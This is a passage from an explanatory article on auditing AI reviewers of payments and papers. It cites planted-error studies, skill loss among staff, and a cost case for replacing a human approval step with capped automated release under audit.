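In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that also measured false alarms. They gave 12 AI reviewers 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, both in their original form and with a total of 357 planted errors. The best detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on the original papers were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of flags, so they cannot be compared with the false alarm rate used for the clerk,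 which is a share of correct outputs.

How a company sets up an AI reviewer matters as much as which one it buys. With the same model and tools, longer instructions raised the share of errors that one system caught by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. That system could look up the papers that an article cited, but never did. Another system was required to look them up, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. For payments, this suggests that software should always fetch the supplier's confirmed account details and compare the payment against them, rather than let an AI model decide whether to look them up.

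A list of required items is more useful than a closer reading for finding omissions, as it would have been at Purolea. Software can block a draft until every item on the list has a matching document.

A clerk who checks payments after an AI reviewer has fewer errors to find, and probably harder ones, just as a second human reviewer does. If the AI reviewer caught 71% of the 20 wrong payments, about 6 would reach the clerk. The clerk would release about 2 of those at a catch rate of 68%, but nearly 5 at 20%.

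Clerks may also lose the ability to find errors by themselves. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in several hospitals. After doctors began using AI to help find precancerous growths, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4%, though other causes are possible. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, staff stay in practice, and the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These results are simulated, but they are a good reason to run some planted-error tests with the AI reviewer switched off.

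The AI reviewer needs its own test on the same planted errors, and a new test whenever the vendor changes the model. Without these tests, the company will not know how many errors the AI misses, just as it did not know how many the human reviewer missed.

### Removing the approval step

Sometimes the right response to a poor test result is to remove the approval step. A letter in The Business Times argues that a bank should ask what risk a human checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does. If 2% of payments are wrong, each error costs $100, and clerks catch 10% of errors, a three-minute review costs $3 and saves an average of 20 cents. Faster reviews would cost less but catch even fewer errors.

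The company could then let software release small payments to verified suppliers, with a limit on each payment and on the daily total. The daily limit is needed because software that repeats a $90 mistake 1,000 times loses $90,000 without exceeding a $100 limit on each payment. Someone should still audit a random sample of payments every month and have the authority to halt the software. The company should decide in advance at what error rate it would restore the approval step, because by the time errors reach that rate, it will have given the clerks other work.

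Where the law requires a person to decide, or a single error could be ruinous, a company that gets a poor test result has to release fewer outputs until it can review them properly.
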